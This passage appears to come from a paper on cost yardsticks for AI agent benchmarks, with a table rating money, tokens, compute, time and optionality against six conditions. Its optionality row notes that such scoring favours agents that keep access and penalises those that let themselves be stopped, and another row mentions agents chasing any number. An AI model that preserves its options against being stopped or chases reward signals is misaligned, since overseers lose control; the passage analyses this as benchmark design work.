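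But Johansson concedes that nobody can observe how much an extra dollar for one person should count against a dollar for another. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, took this as a reason to give up unweighted totals and state the weights openly. That is also the better practice for agent benchmarks, because a leaderboard that adds up dollars or minutes across thousands of users applies weights whether or not its designers meant it to.

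### The yardsticks side by side

The table applies the six conditions to each yardstick as testers have used it so far. The last column describes the agents each yardstick tends to favour or penalise unfairly.

| Yardstick | Desirability | Visibility | Control | Ownership | Separability | Additivity | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a shop | Good for most buyers | Good if prices are on the page | Good | The buyer's loss, not the agent's | Fails if a low price suggests poor quality | Good | Favours agents that always buy the cheapest; penalises those that distrust low prices |
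| Money in a prompt | Doubtful if it buys nothing | Good | Good | Nobody loses anything | Fails if a reward works as an instruction | Good for sums, weaker under risk | Penalises caution; favours agents that chase any number |
| Priced actions | Depends on the agent accepting the scoring rule | Good if the prices are listed | Mostly good | Nobody pays | Fails if the budget hints at difficulty | Good by design | Favours heavy spenders if only the budget limit counts |
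| Tokens | Weak, as the agent may have no reason to save | Needs a running total | Partial | Usually the principal's loss | Poor, as tokens produce the answer | Good within one model and counting rule | Favours brief agents; penalises useful checking |
| Compute | Weak, for the same reason | Poor | Partial | The provider's or principal's loss | Poor, for the same reason | Good if measured directly | Favours small models; penalises useful reasoning |
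| Time | Good only if someone can use the time saved | Poor without a clock | Partial, as servers vary | Usually the waiting user's loss | Fails if delay makes information out of date | Fails for parallel work | Favours fast servers and parallel agents |
| Optionality | Fails under temptation or when options take effort to consider | Poor for options that are hard to find | Mostly good | The agent's and principal's options may conflict | Fails if others react to the options | Poor, as each extra option adds less | Favours agents that keep access; penalises those that finish or let themselves be stopped |
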